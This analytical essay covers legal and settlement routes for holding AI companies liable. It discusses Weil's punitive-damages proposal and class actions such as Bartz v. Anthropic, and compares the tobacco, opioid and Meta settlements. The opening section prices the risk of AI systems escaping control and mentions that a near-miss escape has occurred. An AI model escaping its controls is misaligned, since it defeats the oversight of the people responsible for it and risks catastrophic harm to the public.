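In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, points out that ordinary liability cannot deter the worst outcomes. A company that causes a trillion-dollar disaster would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, and after a bad enough disaster there may be no court left to sue in. The company therefore has too little reason to avoid the risk. Weil proposes making companies pay before such a disaster happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could have turned out far worse, the court should add punitive damages that reflect the larger harm the company risked.

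As a simplified example, suppose each escape of a certain kind has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected cost of each escape is then $100 million. If only one escape in five leads to a successful lawsuit, the punitive damages in that suit have to be $500 million for the company to face the full expected cost. The company would then spend up to $100 million to prevent each escape, even if the actual victim lost only $2 million.

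Weil combines this with strict liability, so that a victim need not prove carelessness. He also proposes compulsory insurance, which would make insurers price the risk and ensure there is money to pay awards. A near miss of roughly this sort has now happened, and Hugging Face would be the natural plaintiff.

Weil's proposal conflicts with current law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or reckless disregard, a requirement the proposal would have to drop. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive awards should seldom exceed nine times the compensation, and the ratio in the example above is 250 to 1. Weil can cite *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in 2007, in a smoker's case against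 Philip Morris, the Court forbade juries to punish a company for injuries to people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit. Legislatures could remove the common-law obstacles but not the constitutional ones.

Calculating the award is an even bigger problem. Nobody knows whether the chance of disaster is one in 10,000 or one in a million, and the award is proportional to that chance, so it could be anywhere from $5 million to $500 million. Experts for each side would defend figures that far apart, and a judge would have no good way to choose between them. Insurers would face the same uncertainty when setting prices.

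The scheme also does nothing about a danger that gives no warning, and it would make disclosure expensive, because a company that reported an escape would give a plaintiff a $500 million claim. California already alleges that OpenAI has withheld information about its incidents. Weil's proposal would therefore need a strict duty to report, with penalties for silence that exceed the likely damages. Some critics add that AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their products, so charging them for all of the risk would discourage useful work. The strength of that objection depends on how large the risk is, which nobody can estimate.

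For now the proposal is more useful to a legislature than to an attorney general. A state that sues over a near miss can seek civil penalties and an injunction, and the injunction does not require quantifying the risk.

### What a state could claim from the example company

If a state has a tenth of the country's people and a tenth of the example company's users, 10 million of those users live there. They have 11,000 serious mental-health crises a year, and the chatbot causes 1,000 of them. At $20,000 per crisis, the public spends $220 million a year. A cost-recovery claim would seek the $20 million a year spent on the crises the chatbot causes. The state would have to show a wrongful act and persuade the court that the loss was not too remote. Families whose chat transcripts provide the strongest evidence would do better with their own product liability suits.

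A consumer protection claim could bring in far more if the company had told users that its chatbot was safe for people in distress. At up to $10,000 per violation, the penalty could reach $10 million if only the 1,000 crises count as violations, or $100 billion, two and a half times the company's yearly revenue, if every user counts as one. New Mexico's verdict suggests a figure in between. It came to roughly $180 per resident in a state of 2.1 million, and the same rate in a state of 34 million would be about $6 billion.

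It is harder to find a legal claim that covers the fraud. Scammers using the company's chatbot take about $100 million a year from the state's residents, but the state can't sue to recover its own costs because it lost almost nothing itself. A consumer protection claim would work only if the company had advertised its safeguards against scams, since otherwise only the scammers lied. Product liability generally excludes financial losses. The remaining option is public nuisance, with the company's contribution measured by its 30 percent share. Winning that claim would pay for fraud prevention but would not refund victims. New Mexico's courts might accept it, but in Oklahoma, under current law, the state would probably get nothing for the fraud.

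## Deciding who sues and who is bound

If a court allowed it, a class action might win refunds for fraud victims who would receive nothing from a nuisance claim. American law has four main ways to combine many claims. They differ in who runs the case, whom the result binds, who receives the money and how far the defendant is protected from further suits. Two of them can be used together. For example, the states' case against Meta was part of a multidistrict litigation, in which one federal judge handles many related suits up to trial.

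| | Who controls the case | Whom the result binds | Who receives the money | What the defendant gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coalition of attorneys general** | State attorneys general, sometimes with private firms | The states that sign, sometimes their counties and cities, seldom injured residents | Mostly governments | An end to the states' suits |
| **Multidistrict litigation** | Lead lawyers chosen by the judge, but each plaintiff decides whether to settle | Plaintiffs who accept an offer | People and bodies that sued | An end to the suits of those who accept |
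| **Class action** | Lawyers for a few named plaintiffs, under the judge's supervision | Every class member who does not opt out | Class members, usually only those who file a claim | An end to nearly all the class's claims |
| **Bankruptcy** | The company, its creditors and a bankruptcy judge | All the company's creditors, including those who voted no | Creditors | An end to all claims against the company, though not against its owners |

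### When a court will certify a class

The lawyers in a class action never meet most of the people they represent, so a judge has to certify the class before the case can bind them. Under the federal rules, the class must be too large for everyone to sue by name, its members must share at least one legal or factual question, and the named plaintiffs must have typical claims and represent the others adequately. If the class seeks damages, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones, a class action must be a better way to decide the dispute than the alternatives, and members must get notice and a chance to leave.

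Injury cases usually fail the test on individual questions. In 1995 a federal judge in New Orleans certified a class of all Americans who had become addicted to nicotine, possibly tens of millions of people. Their lawyers sued over addiction rather than cancer, which made the smokers' cases look more alike. In *Castano v. American Tobacco* (1996) a federal appeals court reversed that decision because smokers would still have had to show individually which company statements they had heard and relied on, and because state laws on fraud and negligence differed. The court also thought that one trial on an untested theory could endanger a whole industry, so the companies might settle out of fear even if the claims were bad. A class of chatbot users who had mental-health crises would be even harder to certify, because their medical histories and conversations would differ.

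The Supreme Court then made it difficult to use a class action to settle claims for injuries that have not yet appeared. In *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), 20 asbestos companies had agreed to settle with everyone exposed to their products, possibly millions of people. Those already ill wanted large payments at once, while those who had only been exposed needed a fund that would last for decades and keep up with inflation. The Court held that the same representatives could not bargain for both groups. It also doubted that notice meant much to people who did not know they had been exposed. Two years later, in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard*, it rejected an asbestos class settlement that members could not opt out of. Fibreboard had argued that its money was limited and claimants had to share it, but it was worth about $235 million and would have kept almost all of that, because its insurers were paying.

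A chatbot maker that wanted one settlement to cover both current and future crises would face the problem that defeated the settlement in *Amchem*. Lawyers can solve that problem for a small group with good records. The National Football League's concussion settlement, which an appeals court upheld in 2016, covered about 20,000 retired players. It gave separate representatives to players already diagnosed and to those who might fall ill later, and it did not cap total payments. The league knew who its players were, and they had all been exposed to the same kind of injury.

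*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) also requires every class member who collects damages in federal court to have suffered a concrete harm. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It sent the false reports to businesses for 1,853 of them. No outsider saw the false information in the other 6,332 files during the period at issue. The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that only the 1,853 could collect damages, because the others had suffered no concrete harm. A risk of future harm may justify a court order to stop the conduct, but not damages. For the example company, this rules out a federal damages class of all 100 million users based only on the risk the chatbot posed to them. State courts have their own rules on standing, which can be more generous.

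Contracts are another obstacle. OpenAI's terms for American consumers require private arbitration for most disputes and forbid class actions, and the Supreme Court has enforced such clauses since 2011. The clauses don't bind an attorney general, who never agreed to them. They probably help explain why the two best-known class settlements with AI companies involved people who were not the companies' customers.

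### Bartz v. Anthropic

The authors who sued Anthropic had an almost ideal case for class certification. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training an AI model on books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library from pirate sites. The authors therefore all had the same complaint about the same act. Copyright law also sets damages per work, normally at least $750 and up to $150,000 for deliberate infringement, so no author had to prove how much they had lost on a particular book.

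Alsup still had to narrow the class to make it workable. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated files, but the class covered only works with a standard book number whose owners had registered the copyright in time. The final list had 482,460 titles and left out many authors, mostly because of paperwork. As Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains, certification turned a suit by three authors into one with a theoretical liability above $70 billion, and Anthropic settled within weeks. The $1.5 billion settlement is about 2 percent of that maximum and about four times the usual minimum.

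The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. According to its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), notices reached rightsholders for 99.5 percent of the listed works, and only 350 valid opt-outs, covering 1,802 works, arrived on time. The court overruled every objection. Many of the objectors wanted their own books added to the list. The court excused two late opt-outs, one of them from a Spanish-speaking writer in Mexico who had suffered a stroke and could not understand the notice. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, subject to any duty to preserve evidence.

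The release covers only class members' claims about the past copying of their books. They keep claims about anything the models produce and about conduct on or after August 25, 2025. In 2011, a court rejected Google's settlement with authors over scanned books because it would have released claims about future conduct.

Payment has begun, and Bloomsbury, a British publisher, has reported receiving £7.2 million, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026). After about $122 million in fees and costs, the settlement fund comes to roughly $3,130 for each claimed book before interest, which authors and publishers then divide. The first instalment of $2,203.56 per book, about 70 percent of the total, was due to go out in the week of November 23, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. The rest depends on a last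 deposit that Anthropic has to make within 30 days of its stock market listing in November. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026) puts that deposit at $450 million plus interest. Books still in dispute between authors and publishers will have to wait for a later round.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI built a facial recognition service from billions of photographs it collected from the internet without permission, and sold the service mainly to the police. People in the photographs sued, largely under an Illinois law that lets residents sue for damages when a company takes their biometric data without consent. Clearview could not pay anything close to what the law allowed. In a settlement that a federal judge in Chicago approved in March 2025, it gave the class a claim to 23 percent of the company, worth about $52 million at the company's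 early 2024 valuation. The class collects if Clearview goes public or someone buys it. A court-appointed official can also sell the stake, or take 17 percent of the company's revenue for a limited period.

Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the Clearview settlement, which compensated people with a stake in the company. They pointed out that nobody knew what the stake would be worth and that the settlement did not require Clearview to change its business. The stake also gives people who objected to the company a financial interest in its growth. But a stake may be the only valuable thing a young AI company with a high valuation and little cash can offer. It would be less useful to people who need money for medical care now.

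### How many people claim

In most class settlements, few people file a claim. The Federal Trade Commission's 2019 study *Consumers and Class Actions* examined 149 consumer settlements and found a median claims rate of 9 percent. The average weighted by the number of people who received notice was 4 percent, which means that larger settlements tended to have lower rates. Email notices produced lower rates than letters. In Facebook's $725 million settlement over sharing users' data with outside companies, approved in 2023, roughly 18 million people filed valid claims, about 7 percent of those eligible.

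*Bartz* is an exception, with claims for 440,490 works, or 91.3 percent. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) contrasts this with estimates of under 10 percent for class actions generally. A claim was worth about $3,000 a book, the administrator had names and addresses, and trade groups kept reminding their members. The reminders seem to have mattered a good deal, since only 54 percent of the works had claims eleven days before the deadline, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update*. Unclaimed money in this kind of settlement goes to the other claimants, so the guild's campaign lowered the payment for authors who had already claimed. If claims had stopped at 54 percent, the payment would have been about $4,876 a work.

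An attorney general can sometimes avoid claim forms. In the states' $700 million settlement with Google over its app store, $630 million was for consumers and the costs of paying them, and most consumers were to receive at least $2 automatically through PayPal or Venmo, according to MultiVu's *State Attorneys General Announce $700 Million Settlement with Google*. Google knew what each customer had bought and where to send the money. A chatbot maker could do the same for subscribers it had overcharged, but not for people who had lost money to scammers, because it has no record of who they are.

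### The opioid suits and the local governments

In most states, counties and cities had received little or none of the tobacco money, though they paid for many of the services that smokers used. When the opioid crisis came, they hired their own lawyers. Several thousand local governments eventually sued, and in December 2017 a federal panel began sending their cases to Judge Polster in Cleveland.

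In a multidistrict litigation, each plaintiff keeps a separate case. The judge appoints lead lawyers, who gather evidence for all the plaintiffs, and then holds a few test trials so that both sides can estimate what the remaining cases are worth. Any settlement binds only those who accept it. Merck, the maker of the painkiller Vioxx, dealt with this in 2007 by offering $4.85 billion on condition that at least 85 percent of the claimants accepted, and nearly all of them did. The opioid companies had a larger problem, since about 34,000 counties and cities could sue and most had not. A company that paid 3,000 of them might still be sued by the others.

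In September 2019 Polster responded by certifying a new kind of class, a "negotiation class" of all the counties and cities, which would bargain with the companies as one body. Any offer would need the support of 75 percent of the members voting, counted in several ways so that neither the large cities nor the small towns could decide alone. Members could leave only at the beginning, which gave the companies the certainty they wanted but meant that towns had to commit before anyone had proposed a sum. Many attorneys general opposed the plan because it would have let the localities negotiate without them. In September 2020 an appeals court rejected it by two votes to one, holding that the federal rules provide for classes that litigate or settle, but not for one that only negotiates.

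The 2021 settlements used financial incentives to give the companies nearly as much protection from further suits as a class would have. Under the distributors' agreement, about 55 percent of a state's share was guaranteed. The rest depended mainly on ending its local governments' claims, either by persuading counties and cities to sign or by blocking their suits by law. Localities that refused could not receive money directly. More than 90 percent of the localities that had sued joined.

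States and localities also had to agree on how to divide the money. Unless they made their own arrangement, 15 percent went to the state, 15 percent to the local governments, and 70 percent to a shared fund for abatement. Many did make their own. North Carolina sends about 85 percent to its local governments, while Ohio gives them 30 percent, the state 15 percent, and a new foundation 55 percent. Unlike in 1998, localities could insist on terms like these because they had their own suits.

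Baltimore stayed out of the national settlements. Five companies that feared a trial settled with it separately for $402.5 million, about $700 for each resident, compared with a national average of roughly $180 if all $60 billion arrives. This comparison overstates the benefit of staying out, because Baltimore has had by far the highest overdose death rate of any large American city, and its refusal lowered what the rest of Maryland could earn. The city then went to trial against McKesson and Cencora, formerly AmerisourceBergen, and in November 2024 a jury awarded it $266 million. In 2025 the judge called that excessive, offered the city about $52 million or a new trial, and refused its request for billions of dollars in abatement.

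### Purdue's bankruptcy

Bankruptcy is the only route that can bind everyone. When a company files, all suits against it stop, and anyone with a claim must bring it to one court by a deadline. Creditors then vote on a plan in groups. The plan binds a whole group if more than half of its voters accept and those who accept hold at least two thirds of the money owed to the group's voters.

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, facing thousands of suits. The Sacklers, who had taken about $11 billion out of the company over the previous decade or so, did not file. They offered up to $6 billion toward the plan if the court also ended opioid suits against them, including suits by people who had not agreed. Fewer than a fifth of eligible creditors voted, and more than 95 percent of those who did accepted the plan.

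In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that bankruptcy law does not allow this. A person who wants a release from every claim has to put their own assets before the court, and the Sacklers had not done so. The dissenting justices warned that victims would lose their compensation, because without a release the family had no reason to pay.

In January 2025 the family still agreed to pay up to $6.5 billion of the $7.4 billion total, and Purdue agreed to pay about $900 million. Creditors who accept their share of the family's money give up their claims against the Sacklers, and those who refuse can go on suing. A judge approved the plan in November 2025. The ruling slightly increased the settlement and protected people who objected, but it also helped delay payment until nearly seven years after the filing. The dissent's warning proved wrong in this case, perhaps because nearly all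 the states wanted a deal and the family considered their agreement alone worth the money.

A financially healthy company can't easily use this route. Johnson & Johnson tried three times to move suits over its talc powder into bankruptcy through subsidiaries, and courts rejected all three attempts, the first because the subsidiary was not in financial distress. A large verdict could push an AI company with heavy losses into bankruptcy, and victims would then compete with its lenders and suppliers for what remained. A founder or investor who had already sold shares would be in roughly the Sacklers' position, but creditors could reach the proceeds only by proving wrongdoing by that person or a fraudulent transfer.

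### What the states gave up to Meta

The Meta agreement shows how little a coalition of attorneys general may be able to release. The states gave up known and unknown claims arising from the conduct they had alleged. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), they can still bring criminal, tax, environmental and most antitrust cases. They can also pursue certain investigations named in a letter from Colorado's attorney general, which the agreement mentions but does not include. Private individuals also keep their claims, as do school districts, cities, tribes and other public bodies whose suits are already pending.

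The limit to pending suits may matter because a town that had not yet sued could find that its state has signed away its claim. That gives local governments a reason to file early against AI companies even if they would prefer to wait. Schools that filed have kept some bargaining power. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled the first school-district test case, brought by Breathitt County in Kentucky, and that about 1,200 districts remain. Their cases are before the same judge as the states' case was.

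About $459 million of Meta's payments resolves a separate set of complaints, which had little to do with teenagers, over outside companies' access to Facebook users' private information. The agreement is a contract among 51 governments, and no state receives its guaranteed payments until a court has entered a consent judgment for that state.

A coalition settlement gets much less scrutiny than a class action. In *Bartz*, almost ten months passed between preliminary and final approval, with notices to half a million people and a hearing. Approval of the Meta agreement took less than a day. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had doubts, particularly about whether the conditional payments would ever fall due, but she would not prolong the litigation "for a tweak", according to the Daily Journal. The residents the states sued for had no right to object or opt out. The justification is that voters can remove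 an attorney general, but that is a weak check on a single settlement.

Coalitions have trouble keeping the states with the strongest cases. The four states on trial were among 29 that had sued in 2023, according to Ortutay, Chan and Huamani in *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement with States*, and states that had never filed shared in the result. New Mexico pursued its own case and won awards worth about $450 per resident, if they survive appeal, while California's share of the settlement is worth between $39 and $56 per resident. A state with a strong case against OpenAI has good reason to consider those figures before joining a coalition, along with the risk of losing on appeal, as Oklahoma did with its entire opioid award.

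The *Bartz* release is a better template for AI settlements than Meta's. AI products change every few months, so a state that gives up unknown claims about a chatbot's safety might also give up claims about harms that a later version has yet to cause. A state could limit its release to named products and to conduct before a fixed date.

### What the lawyers cost

Lawyers' fees have ranged from under 1 percent to about 39 percent of a settlement. Most of the difference comes from the size of the fund, the risk the lawyers took, and whether the public already paid their salaries.

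The tobacco cases set a precedent on lawyers' fees that many states later regretted. Mississippi, Florida and Texas had hired private lawyers who would earn nothing if they lost, and in December 1998 arbitrators awarded them $8.2 billion, equal to nearly a quarter of what the three states were due over 25 years. The tobacco companies paid this on top of the settlements. In the opioid cases, Judge Polster capped contingency fees for local governments' lawyers at 15 percent, and the 2021 agreements set aside more than $2 billion for lawyers, less than a tenth of the total.

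In *Bartz*, the lawyers first asked for 20 percent of the fund, or $300 million, and later for 12.5 percent. The court gave them $101.6 million, or 6.8 percent. It took about 34,400 hours at their normal rates, which averaged $790 an hour, and multiplied the total by 3.75 for the risk and the outcome, so they earned about $2,950 an hour. It also cut the awards to the named plaintiffs from $50,000 to $15,000. The Clearview lawyers sought about 39 percent of the class's stake in the company, which may turn out to be worth little.

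The Meta agreement includes $75 million for the states' costs, less than 1 percent of the total. The full cost is higher, because a private firm, Edelson, represented five of the jurisdictions (Edelson 2026). In a bankruptcy, the company pays its own lawyers and those of the main creditors' committee, which leaves less for everyone else. Professional fees in Purdue's bankruptcy had reached the high hundreds of millions of dollars by 2024.

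A state's own lawyers are the cheapest option, but a small state would struggle to staff a case against a company with $40 billion in revenue. Private lawyers will take the case for a share of the recovery. Reducing their percentage as the recovery grows, and capping the total fee, would prevent fees as large as those in the tobacco litigation without driving good firms away from an untested claim about AI.

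### Routes for the example company

**Mental-health crises.** A multidistrict litigation is the best place for most of the families' own suits. If 500 of the 10,000 crises a year leave a transcript strong enough to support a $2 million claim, those claims total $1 billion, five times the $200 million the public spends on all 10,000 crises. A class settlement would probably pay these families less by averaging their claims with weaker ones, and *Castano* and *Amchem* make class certification unlikely. Consolidation lets the families share the cost of experts and of obtaining the company's internal records, and the company could make a conditional offer like Merck's.

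A coalition of attorneys general should sue alongside the individual plaintiffs to recover public costs and require changes to the chatbot. It could also seek a fund for people whose evidence is too weak for a lawsuit, like the one Purdue's plan provides for some patients. If medical records alone were enough to qualify, a fund that paid $20,000 for each of the 110,000 crises a year among the company's users would cost $2.2 billion a year, and most of the money would go to people the chatbot had not harmed. Applicants would therefore also have to submit chat logs, and the fund would pay more to those whose logs contained stronger evidence of harm from the chatbot.

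The company would have to settle with both the states and the families to resolve the claims against it. A release from the states alone would leave the families' $1 billion in claims open, and Meta is now in that position.

For fraud, a coalition of attorneys general is the only practical route, because nobody can match the victims to a chatbot. Even if a court certified a class and the company put $1 billion into a fund, a 4 percent claims rate would bring in 4 million people who lost an average of $10 each, or $40 million in total. The other $960 million would have to go to charity or to the claimants, who would then each receive 25 times their loss.

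The states could spend most of the money on prevention and still repay the worst losses. In 2017, Western Union admitted that it had allowed scammers to use its money transfers and agreed to pay $586 million, which the federal government used to repay victims who could document what they had sent. Western Union had records of the transfers, and although a chatbot maker has none, the victims' banks usually do.

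An AI fund would also need a rule for victims who cannot show which chatbot was used against them. It could pay each victim 30 percent of their loss, matching the company's share. If the $3.3 billion in total losses consisted entirely of $5,000 thefts, there would be 660,000 victims, and paying each of them $1,500 would cost about $1 billion. The company would then pay only as much as its chatbot helped to steal, and no victim would have to identify the software. A court would be unlikely to impose this formula at trial, but the company and the states could agree to it in a settlement.

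## Setting the amount and the payment schedule

The fraud fund would cost the example company about $1 billion a year for as long as scammers used its chatbot. Before signing, both sides would want to know whether that sum could rise or fall, and what would happen if customers left for a rival that hadn't signed. The tobacco settlement addressed both questions with one formula, which later affected cigarette prices and the states' interests.

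### The tobacco formula

The *Master Settlement Agreement* sets a base payment for every year. It began at $4.5 billion in 2000, reached $9 billion in 2008 and has stayed there. The companies also made five initial payments, worth about $12.7 billion before adjustments. They split the first of these by stock market value, so Philip Morris paid 68 percent. They split the yearly payments by how many cigarettes each company ships.

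An independent auditor adjusts the base each year, roughly as follows:

payment = B × I × [1 − 0.98 × (1 − V/V₀)] × (1 − M)

B is the base. I is the growth in consumer prices since the agreement began, counted as at least 3 percent a year even when inflation is lower. V is the number of cigarettes that the four original companies shipped in the United States in the previous year, and V₀ is the number they shipped in 1997, about 476 billion. M is a reduction for market share lost to companies outside the agreement. (The formula leaves out some smaller terms. For example, the total shrinks by about 11 percent because four states had settled earlier, and it grows a little if the companies' cigarette profits rise enough.)

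The first two percentage points of lost market share do not affect M. Each further point cuts the payment by 3 percent until the payment has been halved, and points beyond that cut it by less. If the companies lose seven points, five count, and the payment falls by 15 percent.

Suppose the annual inflation adjustment has been at its 3 percent minimum for 20 years and shipments have fallen by 60 percent. The $9 billion base grows to $16.3 billion, and the fall in shipments reduces it to $6.7 billion. If the companies have also lost seven percentage points of market share, the payment drops by another $1 billion, to $5.7 billion.

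The 3 percent minimum offset the decline in smoking for a while, because payments keep rising in dollars as long as shipments shrink by less than about 3 percent a year. Shipments have recently shrunk much faster than that. The payments have no end date, as Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement* points out, but they can dwindle to almost nothing.

### Who paid for it

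On the day the states signed, the largest cigarette makers raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack. Each company's share of the payments depends on its shipments, so it owes more for every extra pack it sells, much like a tax on cigarettes. At 1997 sales, $9 billion in payments comes to about 38 cents a pack. Smokers, who have lower incomes on average than other Americans, therefore paid for most of the settlement.

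The higher price also had the benefit of leading some people to smoke less, especially teenagers, who have less money. A fixed sum would not have had the same effect, because a company that owes the same amount whatever it sells gains nothing by raising its price, unless a higher price would already have been profitable. Shareholders would therefore have borne more of the bill.

The formula also gave the states a financial interest in cigarette sales. At a hearing of the North Dakota Legislature in 1999, a representative asked the state's attorney general, Heidi Heitkamp, whether the money would stop if virtually everyone quit smoking, and she said it would. Heitkamp had anticipated this risk and had asked Philip Morris for its market forecast during the negotiations.

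In 2003 an Illinois judge found that Philip Morris had misled smokers about "light" cigarettes, awarded them $10.1 billion, and required a $12 billion bond before the company could appeal. Philip Morris warned that it might then miss its next payment to the states. Attorneys general from more than 30 states asked the judge to lower the bond, and he did. The attorneys general took no position on whether the company had deceived anyone, but they were helping a defendant they had accused of deception a few years earlier. Some states had another reason to worry because they had sold their future payments to bond investors for cash.

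### Competitors outside the agreement

Companies that had not signed the agreement owed nothing and could undercut those that had. The market-share clause protects the signatories from this competition. According to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *NPM Adjustment & Model Statute*, the clause applies only if the original companies ship fewer cigarettes than in 1997, the signatories have lost enough of the market, and an economics firm finds that the agreement was a significant cause of the loss.

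A state that passes a model law and enforces it diligently keeps its full payment even if the agreement did cost the companies market share, according to a 1999 bill file from the Alaska Legislature. The law requires every outside company to join the agreement or put money into escrow for each cigarette it sells. Since 2007 the rate has been 1.88 cents a cigarette before adjustment for inflation, or about 38 cents a pack, almost exactly what the signatories pay. The company deposits the money by April 15 for the previous year's sales (CNMI Office of the Attorney General, *Escrow Agreement 2019*, 2019) and gets it back after 25 years if no state has won a claim against it.

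Every state that joined the agreement passed the law, but the first version refunded any escrow above what a company would have owed that state under the agreement. A company that sold in only a few states could therefore recover most of its deposit. States began closing this loophole in 2003. By then, companies outside the agreement had raised their market share from under half a percent to around 8 percent, enough to put more than $1 billion of one year's payments in dispute.

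The companies started withholding money in 2006, after the economists found that the agreement had contributed to the loss. The states replied that they had enforced their escrow laws. The agreement did not define diligent enforcement, and the two sides spent years in court over who should decide. Nearly every state court sent the question to arbitration. In September 2013, three former federal judges ruled that six of the 15 states that had contested the matter to the end, including Pennsylvania and Missouri, had not diligently enforced their laws for 2003 sales. Arbitrators did not decide the dispute over 2004 sales until 2021.

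States that fail the test also absorb the share of the cut that passing states avoid. If the total cut is $1 billion and the failing states would otherwise receive a tenth of a $6.7 billion payment, they lose their entire $670 million. Each state therefore had reason to hope that the arbitrators would find others lax. About two dozen states settled for part of the disputed money, which led to more litigation over how their departure affected the rest. In 2018 the Tobacco Settlement Authority, which sells bonds backed by Washington state's share, was still warning investors that the reduction "may be material".

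An AI settlement should avoid this clause if possible. The companies that joined the MSA held more than 99 percent of a market whose shares had been stable for years, and economists still took until 2006 to decide why those companies had lost share in 2003. Chatbot makers gain and lose customers whenever someone releases a better model. If the example company's share fell from 60 to 50 percent in a year, the tobacco formula would cut its payment by 24 percent, and no economist could say with much confidence how much of the loss the settlement had caused.

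### Fixed sums in the opioid settlements

The opioid companies owe fixed amounts that do not depend on how many pills they sell. Walgreens owes up to $5.52 billion over 15 years, CVS up to $4.9 billion over ten, Teva up to $3.34 billion over 13 and Allergan up to $2.02 billion over seven. Walmart agreed to pay most of its $2.74 billion in the first year.

Tying payments to sales would have made little sense in the opioid settlements. Doctors were already prescribing fewer opioids, and the states did not want to earn more when doctors prescribed more. The distributors also sell thousands of other products and could spread the cost over all of them. The payments vary instead with the number of governments that join.

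Fixed payments are worth less the later they arrive. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the distributors' $21 billion over 18 years has a present value of about $13.6 billion, the amount the states would have to invest today to produce the same payments. If prices rise 3 percent a year, the last payment will buy about 60 percent of what the first one did. Walmart's early payments lose hardly any value, so its settlement is more generous relative to the others than the totals suggest.

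The states also bear the risk that a company fails before it finishes paying. Mallinckrodt, a maker of generic opioids, agreed in its 2020 bankruptcy to pay about $1.7 billion over eight years. It went bankrupt again in 2023, and the second plan cancelled about $1 billion of that.

### Meta's instalments

Meta's agreement also uses fixed sums, but some depend on what its competitors do. The company owes ten guaranteed instalments of $1,165,662,174.56 each, about $11.66 billion in total, and up to ten conditional instalments of about $502 million each, up to $5.02 billion in total. Including payments for legal costs and the older privacy complaints, PPC Land puts the total between $12.19 billion and $17.21 billion.

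If Meta pays the first guaranteed instalment at once and the rest yearly, the ten guaranteed instalments are worth roughly $9.5 billion today at a 5 percent discount rate. The conditional instalments would add $4.1 billion on the same schedule, but a state that sees a one in four chance of receiving them should value them at about $1 billion. At those odds, the widely reported $17 billion is worth closer to $10.5 billion today, plus the two smaller payments.

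Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. A guaranteed instalment is about 0.6 percent of that, and both kinds together are about 0.8 percent, roughly the 1 percent in the title of Rossini (2026), *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*. But a tax would grow with the company. If Meta's revenue rises by 10 percent a year, the guaranteed instalment in 2035 will be about 0.2 percent of it. By PPC Land's comparison, tobacco payments started at more than 10 percent of the industry's domestic cigarette revenue.

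The fixed schedule spares the states the conflict of interest they had with tobacco, since they receive the same guaranteed sum whether teenagers spend more or less time on Instagram. But it also means that Meta pays the same amount even if its apps become safer.

New Mexico's results suggest that the states that settled may have settled for too little. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) reports that New Mexico, in addition to its child-safety awards, has won a $25 billion judgment against Meta in a data privacy case. That is twice what Meta has guaranteed to 51 jurisdictions, and nearly $12,000 for each person in New Mexico. An appeals court may well cut the judgment drastically, and a figure that large would be a poor measure of anyone's actual loss.

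### Waiting for TikTok, YouTube and Snap

The $5 billion depends on "industry-wide adoption", meaning that TikTok, YouTube and Snap all take on duties equivalent to Meta's on teenagers' daily time, night-time use and age checks. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes three ways a rival can do this. The company can sign a similar settlement or consent decree, become subject to equivalent duties under state or federal law, or comply voluntarily and have an auditor verify its compliance. In each case, the company must also accept at least five years of outside audits, according to PPC Land.

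Accounts of the condition differ. Meta's summary, reported in IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*, names only YouTube and TikTok. Both must adopt the limits and age checks, and each must pay about $5.3 billion, the same amount as the withheld part. Half of the withheld part depends on each company's payment. Leaving Snap out would be sensible, because $5.3 billion is close to its annual revenue. PPC Land describes a single condition covering all three companies. If so, any one of them could stop the states from collecting any of the withheld part.

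If the condition is met, Meta must pay more and tighten its own limits to one hour a day per app and two hours a day in total, with a longer block at night. If the condition is not met within ten years, Meta keeps the money and the looser limits stay. A new app could also undo the condition if it resembled the existing apps, had at least 5 million teenage users and kept them on for 30 minutes a day, four months in a row.

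Meta has a plausible public reason for the clause, since its *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers who hit a limit on one app simply move to another. The clause also serves Meta's business, because its $5 billion buys restrictions on all its rivals if they join, and Meta keeps the money if they refuse. AEI suggests that paying $5.3 billion might be an "off-ramp" from state lawsuits for Google and TikTok. But either company could reasonably wait, since it would keep its money and its teenage users' time until a state beat it in court.

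Keller could find no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. The MSA is a partial precedent, because its market-share clause threatened to cut states' payments unless they acted against the signatories' rivals. Meta's version is better in that states earn more by regulating more companies and don't depend on the defendant's sales. But it is worse in that an attorney general who sues TikTok now has a financial reason to ask for Meta's terms, even if they are wrong for TikTok.

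Two clauses link Meta's agreement to later ones. If a state that signed settles comparable claims with a competitor on easier terms, it has to adjust Meta's terms to match. The MSA had a limited version of this clause. If Meta agrees to stricter terms with any state, all the others get them within 30 days. Together the clauses make it hard to improve on the August agreement, because a state that gives easier terms to a small rival also loosens the rules for Meta, and Meta has to extend any concession it makes to one state to all the others.

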